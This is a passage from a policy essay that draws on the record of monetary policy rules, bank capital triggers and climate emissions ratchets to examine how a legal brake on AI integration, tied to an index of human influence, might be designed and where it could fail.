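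Revised data can even lead historians to explain something that did not happen. In revised data, the federal funds rate in 1992 was below the formula's result, and some observers attributed this to the Federal Reserve's worries about strained banks and borrowers. Orphanides found that the rate was above the formula's result when calculated with the figures available in 1992. Tests of an AI trigger on past data should therefore use the figures as first published.

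*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* partly defends the estimates, arguing that an inaccurate estimate can still be informative if it comes with a realistic range. In the worked case, a gap of −3%, give or take four points, would give an interest rate anywhere from 3.5% to 7.5%. That range includes the right answer, and officials who saw it would have had reason not to rely on 5.5%. A law with a single threshold can use a range only if it also states how probable a breach must be before the brake applies.

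### The inflation of the 1970s

US interest rates in the 1970s look far too low when the Taylor rule is applied to revised data. Taylor concluded in a 1999 paper that following his rule would have avoided the inflation of that decade. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied the rule to the figures the US government published at the time and got interest rates close to the actual ones.

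The main reason was the output gap. The published figures overstated the slack in the economy by about two percentage points in 1969, which lowered the formula's result by one point, and by more than ten in 1975, which lowered it by more than five. In 1975 the government estimated that second-quarter output was about 15% below potential. It revised that estimate to 10% in 1977 and to about 8% by 1979.

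Officials assumed in their estimates that growth would continue as before. The economy had grown by 4.2% a year from 1950 to 1969, and in 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated potential growth at 4.3%. Growth from then until 1998 averaged 2.8%, but the Council lowered its estimate in steps and did not reach 3% until 1979. It also assumed at first that unemployment could fall to 4% without adding to inflation, whereas later estimates of that rate for the period are about 6% or higher.

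A lasting error of this kind produces lasting inflation. If inflation is steady and the real interest rate is at its neutral 2%, the last two terms of Taylor's formula must cancel, so inflation exceeds its target by the amount officials overstate the slack. If they believe output is 6% below potential when it is actually on trend, inflation settles at 8% instead of 2%.

Records of the Federal Reserve's meetings support this account. In August 1970, its rate-setting committee was evenly split over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued that without easing, output would be 5.5% to 6% below potential by the following spring, a gap that mostly disappeared in later data. The committee decided to ease. *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2001) found that the Federal Reserve responded strongly to its own inflation forecasts both before and after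 1979, which counts against the view that it simply tolerated inflation in the earlier period.

Orphanides shows that a sensible formula, Taylor's rule, would have led to much the same mistake as the officials made. He does not claim that they were following the rule, which did not yet exist. His comparison also does not show how much inflation better estimates would have prevented, because that depends on the economic model used. Agreement among experts did not protect against the mistake. Most research on potential output between 1964 and 1974 came close to the Council's estimates or was even more optimistic, partly because everyone was extrapolating from the same years of fast growth.

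### Two unemployment thresholds

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. To encourage borrowing further, they told the public how long rates would stay there. In its December statement, the Federal Reserve (2012) said that it expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and people's long-term inflation expectations stayed stable.

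In August 2013 the Bank of England similarly promised not to raise its rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The promise would lapse if forecast inflation got too high, inflation expectations rose too far or low rates endangered financial stability.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment when announced | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Expected time to reach it | About two and a half years | About three years |
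| Unemployment fell below it | April 2014, after 16 months | Three months to February 2014, after about six months |
| Central bank replaced it | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rate increase | December 2015 | November 2017 |

The forecasts had unemployment falling far too slowly. In the Federal Reserve's projections of December 2012, most officials expected a rate of 6.8% to 7.3% at the end of 2014. Six months later, the *Advance release of table 1 of the Summary of Economic Projections* gave 6.5% to 6.8% for the same date. Unemployment was already down to 6.3% in April 2014.

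Unemployment also fell partly for reasons other than economic recovery. In the United States, some people had stopped looking for work, so the official rate no longer counted them. In Britain, output per worker was unusually weak, so firms hired more people for the amount they produced than the Bank of England had expected. In both countries, unemployment therefore approached its threshold before the economy had recovered as much as officials had expected.

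Both central banks dropped their unemployment thresholds just before the official rate reached them. The latest published rate was 6.7% when the Federal Reserve did so and 7.1% when the Bank of England did. The Federal Reserve replaced its threshold with a general assessment of the labour market, inflation and financial conditions. The Bank of England said it wanted to use up spare capacity of about 1% to 1.5% of GDP before raising interest rates. It had replaced a published statistic with an estimate of the output gap, which was smaller than the typical revision that Orphanides and van Norden found in the American figures.

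Neither bank broke its promise, because each had promised only not to raise rates before unemployment reached a certain level. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) show that some officials worried in advance that the public would take the thresholds for triggers that would raise rates immediately, while others wanted to make clear that the committee would not follow the numbers mechanically. The thresholds worked as reassurance that rates would not rise soon, but they were much less useful as a guide to when rates would rise. The Federal Reserve first raised rates 20 months after unemployment crossed its threshold, and the Bank of England waited more than three and a half years.

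A legislature could make the same mistake about timing with a brake on AI. It might choose a threshold that it expects the indicator to reach in three years, and the indicator might reach it in six months, before the regulator has hired staff or written the rules. The freedom to reinterpret the threshold would also be more dangerous for an AI brake. The central banks used that freedom to keep interest rates low for longer, which was popular. Officials in charge of an AI brake would face the most pressure to reinterpret its threshold when the brake was about to cost firms money.

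### Waiting for realised data

The Federal Reserve tried a different remedy for unreliable estimates in August 2020. In 2012 most of its officials had thought unemployment could not stay below about 5% to 6% in the long run. By the end of 2019 it was 3.5%, and inflation was still below target. Under the new framework, the Federal Reserve would therefore respond when employment fell short of its maximum, but no longer when it merely seemed too high. It would also allow inflation to run moderately above 2% for a while after a period below target. In September 2020 it added that it would keep its interest rate near zero until the labour market had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it.

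This approach relied less on forecasts, but it responded late. Inflation passed 2% in March 2021, and the Federal Reserve first raised rates a year later, when inflation was above 6%. By mid-2021 its preferred measure of inflation was about 4%. Even if output had been 2% below potential, Taylor's formula would have given an interest rate of 6%.

The framework was only part of the reason for the delay. Officials also expected the inflation to be temporary, as Taylor had correctly expected of the 1990 oil shock. The Bank of England had no average inflation target, yet it waited until December 2021 to raise rates, and by then British inflation was above 5%.

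In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped its policy of deliberately letting inflation overshoot its target, along with its exclusive focus on employment shortfalls. The Fed still accepts in its revised statement that employment can exceed the estimated maximum without causing inflation. But Jerome Powell, its chair, said that acting before inflation rises would probably be justified if a tight labour market threatened price stability. Over five years, the Fed had moved away from acting on uncertain estimates and then part of the way back, because waiting for certainty had also done harm.

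### From interest rates to human influence

An index of human influence would be open to revision, like the output gap, if its threshold depended on an estimate of how much influence people need or would normally have. Orphanides suggests that central banks could instead target the growth of total spending in the economy, which requires no estimate of potential output. The Sahm rule, a recession signal, similarly compares unemployment with its recent low. An index of human influence could measure the fall from a recorded starting point, such as the share of planted errors that caseworkers caught in 2026. Such a measure cannot show whether the starting point was adequate, but later estimates of a trend would not change the measure.

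Central banks also get feedback that a regulator of AI might lack. When the estimated output gap was wrong in the 1970s, inflation rose, and by 1974 the Council of Economic Advisers had begun to lower its estimates. An overly optimistic index of human influence might produce no such signal.

Another difference is that economists have decades of data on how interest rates affect inflation and output, while nobody has any data on how a brake on AI would affect human influence. Even with their data, the nine economic models behind Taylor's proposal did not agree on how strongly the rate should respond. For a brake on AI, the strength of the response matters a great deal. Suppose an index of human influence would fall by two points a year without a brake, and each point lost leads to a tightening that slows the fall by 0.2 points a year. The decline stops only when the index has lost ten points,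 since 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the point of no return is eight points down, the brake fails even though everyone applies it as planned.

Delay makes this worse. With the 57-month total lag from the earlier example, the same index would lose about 14.5 points before recovering to ten below its starting value. Doubling the strength of the response would halve the eventual loss if there were no lag, but with this lag it would make the index swing ever more widely, because each tightening or loosening would respond to conditions almost five years old. A proportional brake therefore needs fast data and quick effects as much as a threshold does.

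The most important difference is that central banks can correct their mistakes. The misreading of the 1970s lasted about a decade, but the Federal Reserve still brought inflation down by raising its rate to around 19% in 1981, though this caused a severe recession. From March 2022 it raised the rate from near zero to more than 5% in 16 months, and inflation fell again. In the earlier example, human influence passes the point of no return six years after the first detectable fall, so a decade-long misreading would leave no time for a correction.

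## The record of bank capital triggers

Banking crises build up over years in ways that look harmless at the time, as a slow loss of human influence might, and they are hard to correct late. Once a crisis has begun, banks struggle to raise capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. After the crisis that started in 2007, regulators therefore agreed on a formula to help them judge, years ahead, when banks should hold more capital.

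### The credit gap and the buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes a Basel III rule that requires banks to hold extra capital while credit is booming. In a crisis, the authorities lift the requirement so that banks can absorb losses without cutting lending to satisfy the rules. The committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the major economies, regards any dampening of the boom as a side benefit. The buffer is mainly a reserve for use after things go wrong, whereas a brake on AI integration would have to prevent the harm itself.

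The formula starts from the credit that households and non-financial firms owe to any lender, as a percentage of GDP. Subtracting the long-term trend of this ratio gives the credit gap. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which picks a trend value μ for each quarter so as to minimise

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

where c is the credit ratio. The first sum penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises one that bends. A higher smoothing parameter λ therefore gives a straighter line. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on the business cycle. The committee uses 400,000, which suits cycles about four times as long. Its trend is also one-sided, meaning that the value for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

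The formula then converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more):

- gap of 2 points or less: no buffer
- gap between 2 and 10 points: 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8
- gap of 10 points or more: 2.5%

A gap of 6 points gives 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25%, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

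Reductions apply immediately, but banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase because they need time to retain profits or sell shares. The committee also allowed for this effect lag when it set the lower threshold at 2 points. It wanted the gap to pass that level at least two to three years before a crisis.

The committee's British figures show how this would have worked before 2007. The last column allows three months for credit data to appear and a full year's notice for banks.

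| Quarter | Credit gap (points) | Buffer under the formula | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2004 | 2.8 | 0.25% | January 2006 |
| January to March 2006 | 6.2 | 1.3% | July 2007 |
| April to June 2006 | 9.7 | 2.4% | October 2007 |
| July to September 2006 | 10.0 | 2.5% | January 2008 |

The committee dates the British crisis to the third quarter of 2007. The first warning came three years earlier, but banks would still have entered the crisis with only about half the full buffer, because the formula requires little while the gap is small and the gap grew mostly in 2006. The same could happen to a brake that tightens in proportion to an indicator. If the indicator moves slowly at first and then quickly, the brake may start early and still be too weak when it is needed.

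The rules also deal with a version of the problem of rival states. When a country raises its buffer, foreign banks must also hold the extra capital against their loans there. Their home regulators may set a higher rate than the host country's, but not a lower one. A country can therefore tighten without just losing business to foreign lenders, as long as other countries keep to the agreement.

### Choosing the thresholds

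*Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011), which followed the research behind the formula, tested how well various indicators would have warned of banking crises. It used data on 36 countries and 49 crises, though not every indicator was available for all of them. An indicator signals a crisis in any quarter when it exceeds a threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis begins within three years. The paper's noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet quarters with a false alarm divided by the share of crises that the indicator predicted.

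| Threshold for the credit gap | Crises predicted | Quiet quarters with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 13% |

A threshold of 14 points gives the lowest ratio but misses more than half of the crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that predict at least two thirds of crises, and found it at 10 points. No other indicator did as well under this condition on the full data. The two-thirds minimum reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm. A higher minimum would make sense for a loss that could be irreversible.

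A low noise-to-signal ratio also doesn't mean that an alarm is probably right. Crises in these countries occurred once every 20 to 25 years. Of the 100 quarters in 25 years, 12 fall in the three years before a crisis and 80 are quiet. The test excludes the other 8, which fall in the two years after the crisis starts. At a threshold of 10 points, about 9 of the quiet quarters produce false alarms, and at most 8 of the pre-crisis quarters produce correct ones. So at best about half of the alarms precede a crisis, and at a threshold of 2 points about a quarter do. The share is lower for rarer events.

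Some of the false alarms were only early, or came before severe strains that never became a full crisis. Others seem to have been mistakes. According to the Basel Committee's figures, Australia's average gap stayed above 10 points every year from 2004 to 2008 without a banking crisis.

The credit gap also missed crises that came from abroad. In the year before the 2007 crisis, Germany's gap averaged −11 points, so the formula would have required no extra capital, but German banks had large foreign exposures. A national index of human influence could similarly miss a loss of influence if AI systems run from other countries took over important domestic decisions.

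Several plausible indicators were poor warnings because they looked best just before trouble. Drehmann and colleagues applied a standard risk formula to a typical portfolio of loans and bonds and found that the capital it required would have been at its lowest just before the 2007 crisis. Bank profits and the price of insurance against bank defaults were also poor warnings. These measures largely reflect how safe lending seems at the time, and it seems safe during a boom.

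The gap does not show when to release the buffer. After a crisis begins, credit often keeps growing while GDP falls, because firms draw on loans banks have already promised them. Britain's gap reached 23.8 points in early 2009, when the formula would have required the full buffer from banks that needed to use it. No economic or banking indicator signalled the start of as many as two thirds of the crises. The best, a fall in annual credit growth below 8%, signalled 43%. A brake on AI might also need one indicator for applying it and another for lifting it, and there would be even less evidence for the second.

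Later tests of the credit-to-GDP gap as a warning of crises gave mixed results. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) compared six indicators across 26 countries. The gap performed best two to five years before a crisis, but the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt performed better closer to the crisis. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017) studied 34 countries and found other credit indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios than the gap.

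### Unreliable trends

The credit gap, like the output gap, depends on an estimated trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, repeated Orphanides and van Norden's analysis of the output gap for the credit gap. They compared estimates of the US credit gap from 1980 to 2010 that used only earlier data with estimates that used the whole period. The two differed by about as much as the size of the gap itself, and with the committee's smoothing parameter, they had opposite signs 27% of the time. As with the output gap, most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the series rather than from revisions to the data.

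Most of the errors were false alarms. Of the quarters that the real-time gap put in the top tenth of its range, only 40% were also in the top tenth by the final estimate. But the real-time gap flagged 91% of the quarters that the final estimate put in the top tenth.

Edge and Meisenzahl calculated how much false alarms in late 2001 and mid-2003 could have reduced bank lending. A 2% buffer at the end of 2001 would have left American banks $24.4 billion short of capital. Earlier studies suggested that banks cut lending by $1.86 to $3.16 for each dollar they are short. The total reduction would have been between $45 billion and $141 billion. The higher figure assumes that banks also build up a safety margin of their own. In that case, lending would have shrunk in the year after the 2001 recession instead of staying flat.

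Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the gap should be judged only by how well it warns of crises, not by whether it measures the "right" amount of credit. Drehmann and colleagues used the one-sided trend in all their tests, so their results already include the errors of estimating a trend at the end of a series. If a real-time gap of 10 points tends to come before crises, it is a useful warning even if a later estimate lowers it to 5.

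The American case partly supports them. According to the Basel Committee's figures, the US credit-to-GDP gap never fell below 6.9 percentage points in the five years before the 2007 crisis. The formula would have kept the buffer above 1.5% throughout, so banks that had built one up in 2003 would still have had it when they needed it. But the 2003 alarm came four years early, and the buffer would still have reduced lending after the 2001 recession.

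This defence depends on a record of past crises. Gradual disempowerment has no such record, so the accuracy of the estimate would matter more for AI than for banks.

### Higher requirements in a recession

Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, object that the formula, applied mechanically, would tend to lower capital requirements when the economy grows fast and raise them when it grows slowly, the opposite of what is intended. They prefer a rule that adjusts capital requirements according to GDP growth.

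The problem comes from dividing by GDP. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and 2 points above its trend, so the formula sets no buffer. GDP then falls by 4% while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to 156.25%, and if the trend hasn't moved, the gap is 8.25 points. The formula now sets a buffer of almost 2%, during a recession and without any new borrowing. An index that divides AI's contribution by total output would have the same weakness.

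Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested the claim on 53 countries from 1980 to 2013. The correlation between the credit gap and economic growth was negative, as Repullo and Saurina had said, but only −0.08. It was close to zero (0.02) when they left out crises and periods when the gap was too small to require a buffer. The correlation varied widely between countries, however. With the same exclusions, it was −0.36 in France and 0.44 in Britain.

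They also argue that the buffer exists to protect banks from the financial cycle, which is longer than the business cycle and often diverges from it. A rule based on GDP growth would therefore not serve the buffer's purpose. By their account, raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers GDP by only 0.1% to 0.2%. They concede that increasing the buffer in a recession could meet strong political resistance even when it is justified.

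Their statistical reply assumes that the authorities release the buffer when a crisis begins, although following the formula would not lead them to do so. The Basel Committee warns against following the guide when it has risen only because GDP has fallen. Repullo and Saurina's objection is therefore strong against an automatic rule but weaker against the system the committee adopted, which relies on officials to override the formula.

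### Guided discretion in practice

The committee had ruled out an automatic rule from the start. *Crisis Aftermath* quotes its reasoning that such a rule would require confidence that the indicator would never give false signals, and that "this level of confidence will not be possible." Under the resulting system of guided discretion, national authorities publish the formula's reference value, consider other evidence and explain their decisions. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, the relevant part of the EU's 2013 bank capital directive, likewise provides for both a calculated buffer guide and principles for exercising judgement.

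Most authorities left the buffer at zero. By early 2020, Sweden, Norway, Hong Kong, Britain and some others had raised theirs, but most of the euro area had little or no buffer, and the United States had never raised its buffer above zero. The system was still new, having taken full effect only in January 2019. Raising the buffer also has an immediate, visible cost for banks and borrowers, while the benefit comes only if there is a crisis.

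The formula itself gave officials little reason to act, because the previous boom had raised its trend. Britain's trend climbed from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to 150% in mid-2009. Credit could then have stood at nearly 152% of GDP without the formula calling for a buffer, a level it had first reached in early 2008, when the crisis was already under way. An index of human influence measured against its own recent trend would have the same flaw. After a decade of decline, the lower level would look normal and the index would no longer raise an alarm.

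When the pandemic hit in March 2020, the authorities released their buffers within days. Sweden cut its buffer rate from 2.5% to zero, and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero on 11 March and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Governments were also guaranteeing loans, so the effect of the release is hard to isolate. But the episode shows that officials can decide very quickly when they are loosening a rule and nobody objects.

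Because of the notice period, some planned increases in capital buffers were not in place when the pandemic arrived. In December 2019 the Bank of England announced an increase from 1% to 2%, due a year later. The pandemic came after three months, so British banks never built up the second half of the buffer. Germany had announced a first buffer of 0.25% for July 2020 and cancelled it in March. No credit indicator could have given earlier warning, because the shock had nothing to do with credit.

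Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold a buffer even in normal times because the warning may come late or not at all. The Bank of England had already adopted this approach in 2016, with a rate of about 1% that it later raised to 2%. The Basel Committee supported it as a voluntary option in October 2022. Australia's regulator set a standing rate of 1% from January 2023, and the Netherlands reached 2% in May 2024.

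The approach was still spreading in 2025. Spain introduced a buffer of 0.5% that October and planned to raise it to 1% in October 2026. The Bank of England kept its rate at 2% in December 2025, while the American buffer remained at zero. After a decade with the formula, many regulators had in effect decided to rely less on an early signal and more on a standing margin. A standing margin could also be an option for AI.

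A standing rate costs something every year, even when nothing is wrong. For a bank buffer, the cost seems modest if the estimates of Drehmann and Tsatsaronis are right. But the rate avoids the hardest political decision, tightening during a boom when everyone is making money. Authorities can introduce it gradually in a quiet period, and then they only have to loosen it in a crisis.

Regulators can now also set a separate buffer for one kind of lending, such as home loans, under guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). This helps when risk is building up in one sector but the national average looks normal. A brake on AI integration could also be set by sector, since integration is at least as uneven.

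### When supervisors have to act

American law also has a trigger that leaves supervisors much less choice. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties mandatory measures to a bank's own capital.

A bank with total capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets can count as well capitalised if it also meets the other ratios. Below 8%, it must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 6%, supervisors must take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or accept a merger. If its tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money without items such as goodwill) falls to 2% of total assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to close it or put it under official control.

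The decision lag is therefore short once reported capital has fallen. But reported capital falls only after a bank has made bad loans, its borrowers have missed payments, and it has recorded the losses. Accounting rules can delay this further. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and its bonds lose 8 in market value. If it intends to hold the bonds until they mature, it can keep valuing them at roughly what it paid. Its reported capital stays at 10, although only 2 would remain if it had to sell them.

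The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011, after more than 300 banks had failed in three years. Use of the procedure had grown tenfold since 2008. Every bank that went through it because of falling capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had not gone through it.

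The GAO concluded that capital lags behind other signs of a bank's health, such as earnings and loan quality. The mandatory trigger was tied to capital, and regulators had discretion over whether to act on the earlier signs. They had often spotted problems well before a bank failed but had not always acted. The GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

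The bank failures of 2023 showed the same weakness but happened much faster. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank were all well capitalised according to their latest reports. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it intended to keep, against about $16 billion of equity. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Supervisors closed it on the morning of 10 March. The capital triggers could not take effect in time because they relied on quarterly reports and gave banks weeks to submit a plan.

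In April 2023 the GAO reported that supervisors had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank over the previous five years but had not escalated their response in time. The following year it asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that do not depend on capital. Like bank capital, labour's share of income could turn out to be a late indicator of AI's effect on human influence. A law that forced the government to act when that share fell would remove the delay in deciding, but the brake could still come too late. If caseworkers' ability to catch planted errors falls earlier, as seems likely, a mandatory trigger based on that ability would do more good.

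## The record of emissions targets that tighten over time

Most of the harm from carbon dioxide comes after it is emitted, and much of that harm lasts for centuries. Climate policy therefore resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than interest rates or bank capital do. Governments have set emissions targets for more than thirty years, and a few have passed laws that tighten when a country misses them.

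### A budget for a harm that arrives late

Warming depends mainly on the total CO2 people have emitted, and much less on this year's emissions. Part of each tonne stays in the air for centuries. If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon, which cools the planet, but they would also absorb less heat, which warms it. The two effects roughly cancel, so the temperature would stay near its peak while ice sheets kept melting.

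The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the warming at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Because the relation is close to a straight line, a temperature limit can be converted into a carbon budget:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other causes) / warming per tonne

The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) puts warming so far at roughly 1.4°C. If other gases add no further warming, the world can emit about 220 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide (likely range 160 to 370 billion) before reaching 1.5°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that would take between four and nine years.

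Governments can estimate a year's emissions within months. Warming takes much longer to establish, because scientists average it over about two decades to remove natural swings. A government that waited for the average to cross 1.5°C would learn of it around ten years late.

A budget also gives courts a standard to apply before the harm occurs. In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an estimate that the country could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020. German law allowed emissions until 2030 that would have used up most of this. The court ruled the law partly unconstitutional because the cuts left for after 2030 would be so steep that they would threaten people's freedoms. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to 65%.

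But a carbon budget limits emissions only if somebody enforces it. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world could no longer limit its overshoot of 1.5°C to 0.1°C. Its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the lowest peak still possible at 1.7°C to 1.8°C, which would require emissions to fall by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035. Staying close to 1.5°C would have required cuts of 5.0% a year starting in 2019, so after six years of delay the world would have to cut emissions faster and would still reach a higher peak.

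### The Paris ratchet

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and submits a new pledge every five years. The agreement says that each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Countries also assess their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, which is meant to inform the next round of pledges. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025.

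Only 13 of 195 parties submitted their 2035 climate pledges by the UN deadline, and those that missed it produced 83% of global emissions (Dunne, 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). By the end of August 2026, 154 parties had submitted pledges (National Herald, 2026, *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035*). A draft decision from that year's climate summit puts the total at 167 by 18 November, 21 months after the deadline (UNFCCC, 2026, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*).

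The pledges also fall far short of the goals. UNEP estimates that fully implementing them would reduce emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035, whereas the lowest-overshoot path requires a 45% reduction. The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that combines all greenhouse gases), or 6 billion for a path that stays below 2°C. A week later, the UN's climate secretariat estimated a reduction of 6% from 2019 levels, or 9% if countries also meet their targets that depend on outside help.

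UNEP measured the gap of 16 billion tonnes against a new, looser path. Against the 1.5°C path in its 2025 report, the gap would have been 25 billion. The change was reasonable, since the old path had become impossible, but anyone who compared the headline figures would see progress that had not happened. The gap between pledges and policies also seemed to narrow. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this was largely because UNEP had removed the US pledge from its calculations after the United States left the agreement. An index of human influence could improve in the same way if its compilers lowered the standard or dropped the countries doing worst.

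The Paris Agreement has probably had some effect. In November 2025 the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, compared the 12% fall in emissions then projected for 2035 with the rise of 20% to 48% expected before the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power explains part of the difference. But Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that climate action has stalled for five years. It projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, slightly more than the tracker projected from 2021 to 2024.

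The Paris Agreement is a ratchet in procedure only, since a country that misses its target faces no penalty, a weak pledge is still valid, and any country can leave. The cycle is also slow. If emissions in 2024 were higher than planned, the next stocktake would take this into account. It is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* (2026). New pledges follow in 2030 and will set targets for 2040, 16 years after the excess emissions. Some national and European rules instead change a tax, a supply of permits or a ministry's legal duties as soon as the figures cross a threshold.

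### The Swiss levy

Switzerland has taxed the CO2 from heating oil, gas and coal since 2008. The government set out in advance how the levy would rise if emissions from these fuels stayed too high, so no new vote was needed when they did.

| Start of the new rate | Levy per tonne of CO2 | Emissions that caused it, relative to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 12 francs | Above 94% in 2006 |
| January 2010 | 36 francs | Above 86.5% in 2008 |
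| January 2014 | 60 francs | Above 79% in 2012 |
| January 2016 | 84 francs | Above 78% in 2014 |
| January 2018 | 96 francs | Above 73% in 2016 |
| January 2022 | 120 francs | Above 67% in 2020 |

An increase in the levy to 24 francs in 2009 never took effect, because emissions in 2007 met the target. Some later increases depended on how far emissions exceeded the target. If emissions in 2014 had been between 76% and 78% of the 1990 level, the levy would have risen only to 72 francs. For the later increases, the authorities also adjusted the emissions figures for the weather, so that a mild winter would not count as progress.

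The higher rate took effect one year after the end of the year whose emissions triggered it. Its effect on emissions took longer, because heating systems last about two decades and owners rarely replace them early. Even at 120 francs per tonne of CO2, the levy adds only about 0.32 francs to a litre of heating oil. In 2020, weather-adjusted emissions from these fuels were 31% below their 1990 level, and a 33% reduction would have prevented the last increase.

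The Swiss rule keeps tightening as long as the country misses its targets, which makes it stronger than a response proportional to the miss. In the earlier example of an index falling by two points a year, a proportional brake stopped the decline only after the index had lost ten points. Suppose instead that each year of decline adds a step to the brake, and each step slows the fall by half a point a year. If there are no delays, the index loses 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, then stops falling after a total loss of five. But if the law allows only three steps, the index keeps losing half a point a year indefinitely.

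The Swiss levy has reached such a ceiling. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a new CO2 Act that would have raised the maximum from 120 francs to 210 and introduced other measures, such as a tax on air tickets. But the following month the government announced the increase to 120 francs under the existing rule, and it took effect as planned. The Act in force since 2025 keeps the levy at 120 francs.

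Several features probably made the levy easier to accept. About two thirds of the revenue goes back to residents and firms, and most of the rest pays for building renovation. Firms can avoid the levy by committing to cut their own emissions. The levy also leaves out petrol and diesel, which are harder to tax.

### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

Power stations, factories and airlines in the EU must hand in one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Governments auction many allowances, and firms can keep those they don't use. After the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions, the surplus grew to about two billion allowances, and the price became too low to encourage much investment in cleaner technology.

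The Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019, changes the number of allowances for auction according to the size of this surplus. The European Commission calculates the surplus at the end of each year and publishes it by June. Withdrawals then run for 12 months from September. The *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025*, a notice by the European Commission (2026), applies the current formula for withdrawals, and *EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* describes the release of allowances when they are scarce:

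- surplus below 400 million: release 100 million allowances
- surplus from 400 to 833 million: no change
- surplus from 833 to 1,096 million: withdraw the surplus minus 833 million
- surplus above 1,096 million: withdraw 24% of the surplus

If the surplus is 1,200 million, the reserve takes in 0.24 × 1,200 = 288 million allowances, or 24 million a month.

The middle band was added in a reform of 2023. Before that, the 24% rule applied to any surplus above 833 million.

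| Surplus (millions) | Withdrawal under the old rule | Withdrawal under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 832 | 0 | 0 |
| 834 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,023.5 | 246 | 190.5 |
| 1,200 | 288 | 288 |

Under the old rule, a difference of two million allowances in the surplus could remove 200 million from the auctions, worth €14 billion at a price of €70 each. Traders would have had to guess whether the surplus would exceed the threshold, and a large firm might have tried to influence the result. The current rule has no such jump at either end of the band between 833 million and 1,096 million. Within the band, it removes the surplus above 833 million, which rises from zero to 263 million, the same as 24% of 1,096 million. Only the release of 100 million allowances when the surplus falls below 400 million still starts abruptly.

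The smoothing has already reduced the number of allowances withdrawn. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* reports a surplus of 1,023.5 million allowances at the end of 2025. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) puts the resulting withdrawal at 190.5 million, 85 million less than the year before. Under the old formula, the withdrawal would have been 55 million larger.

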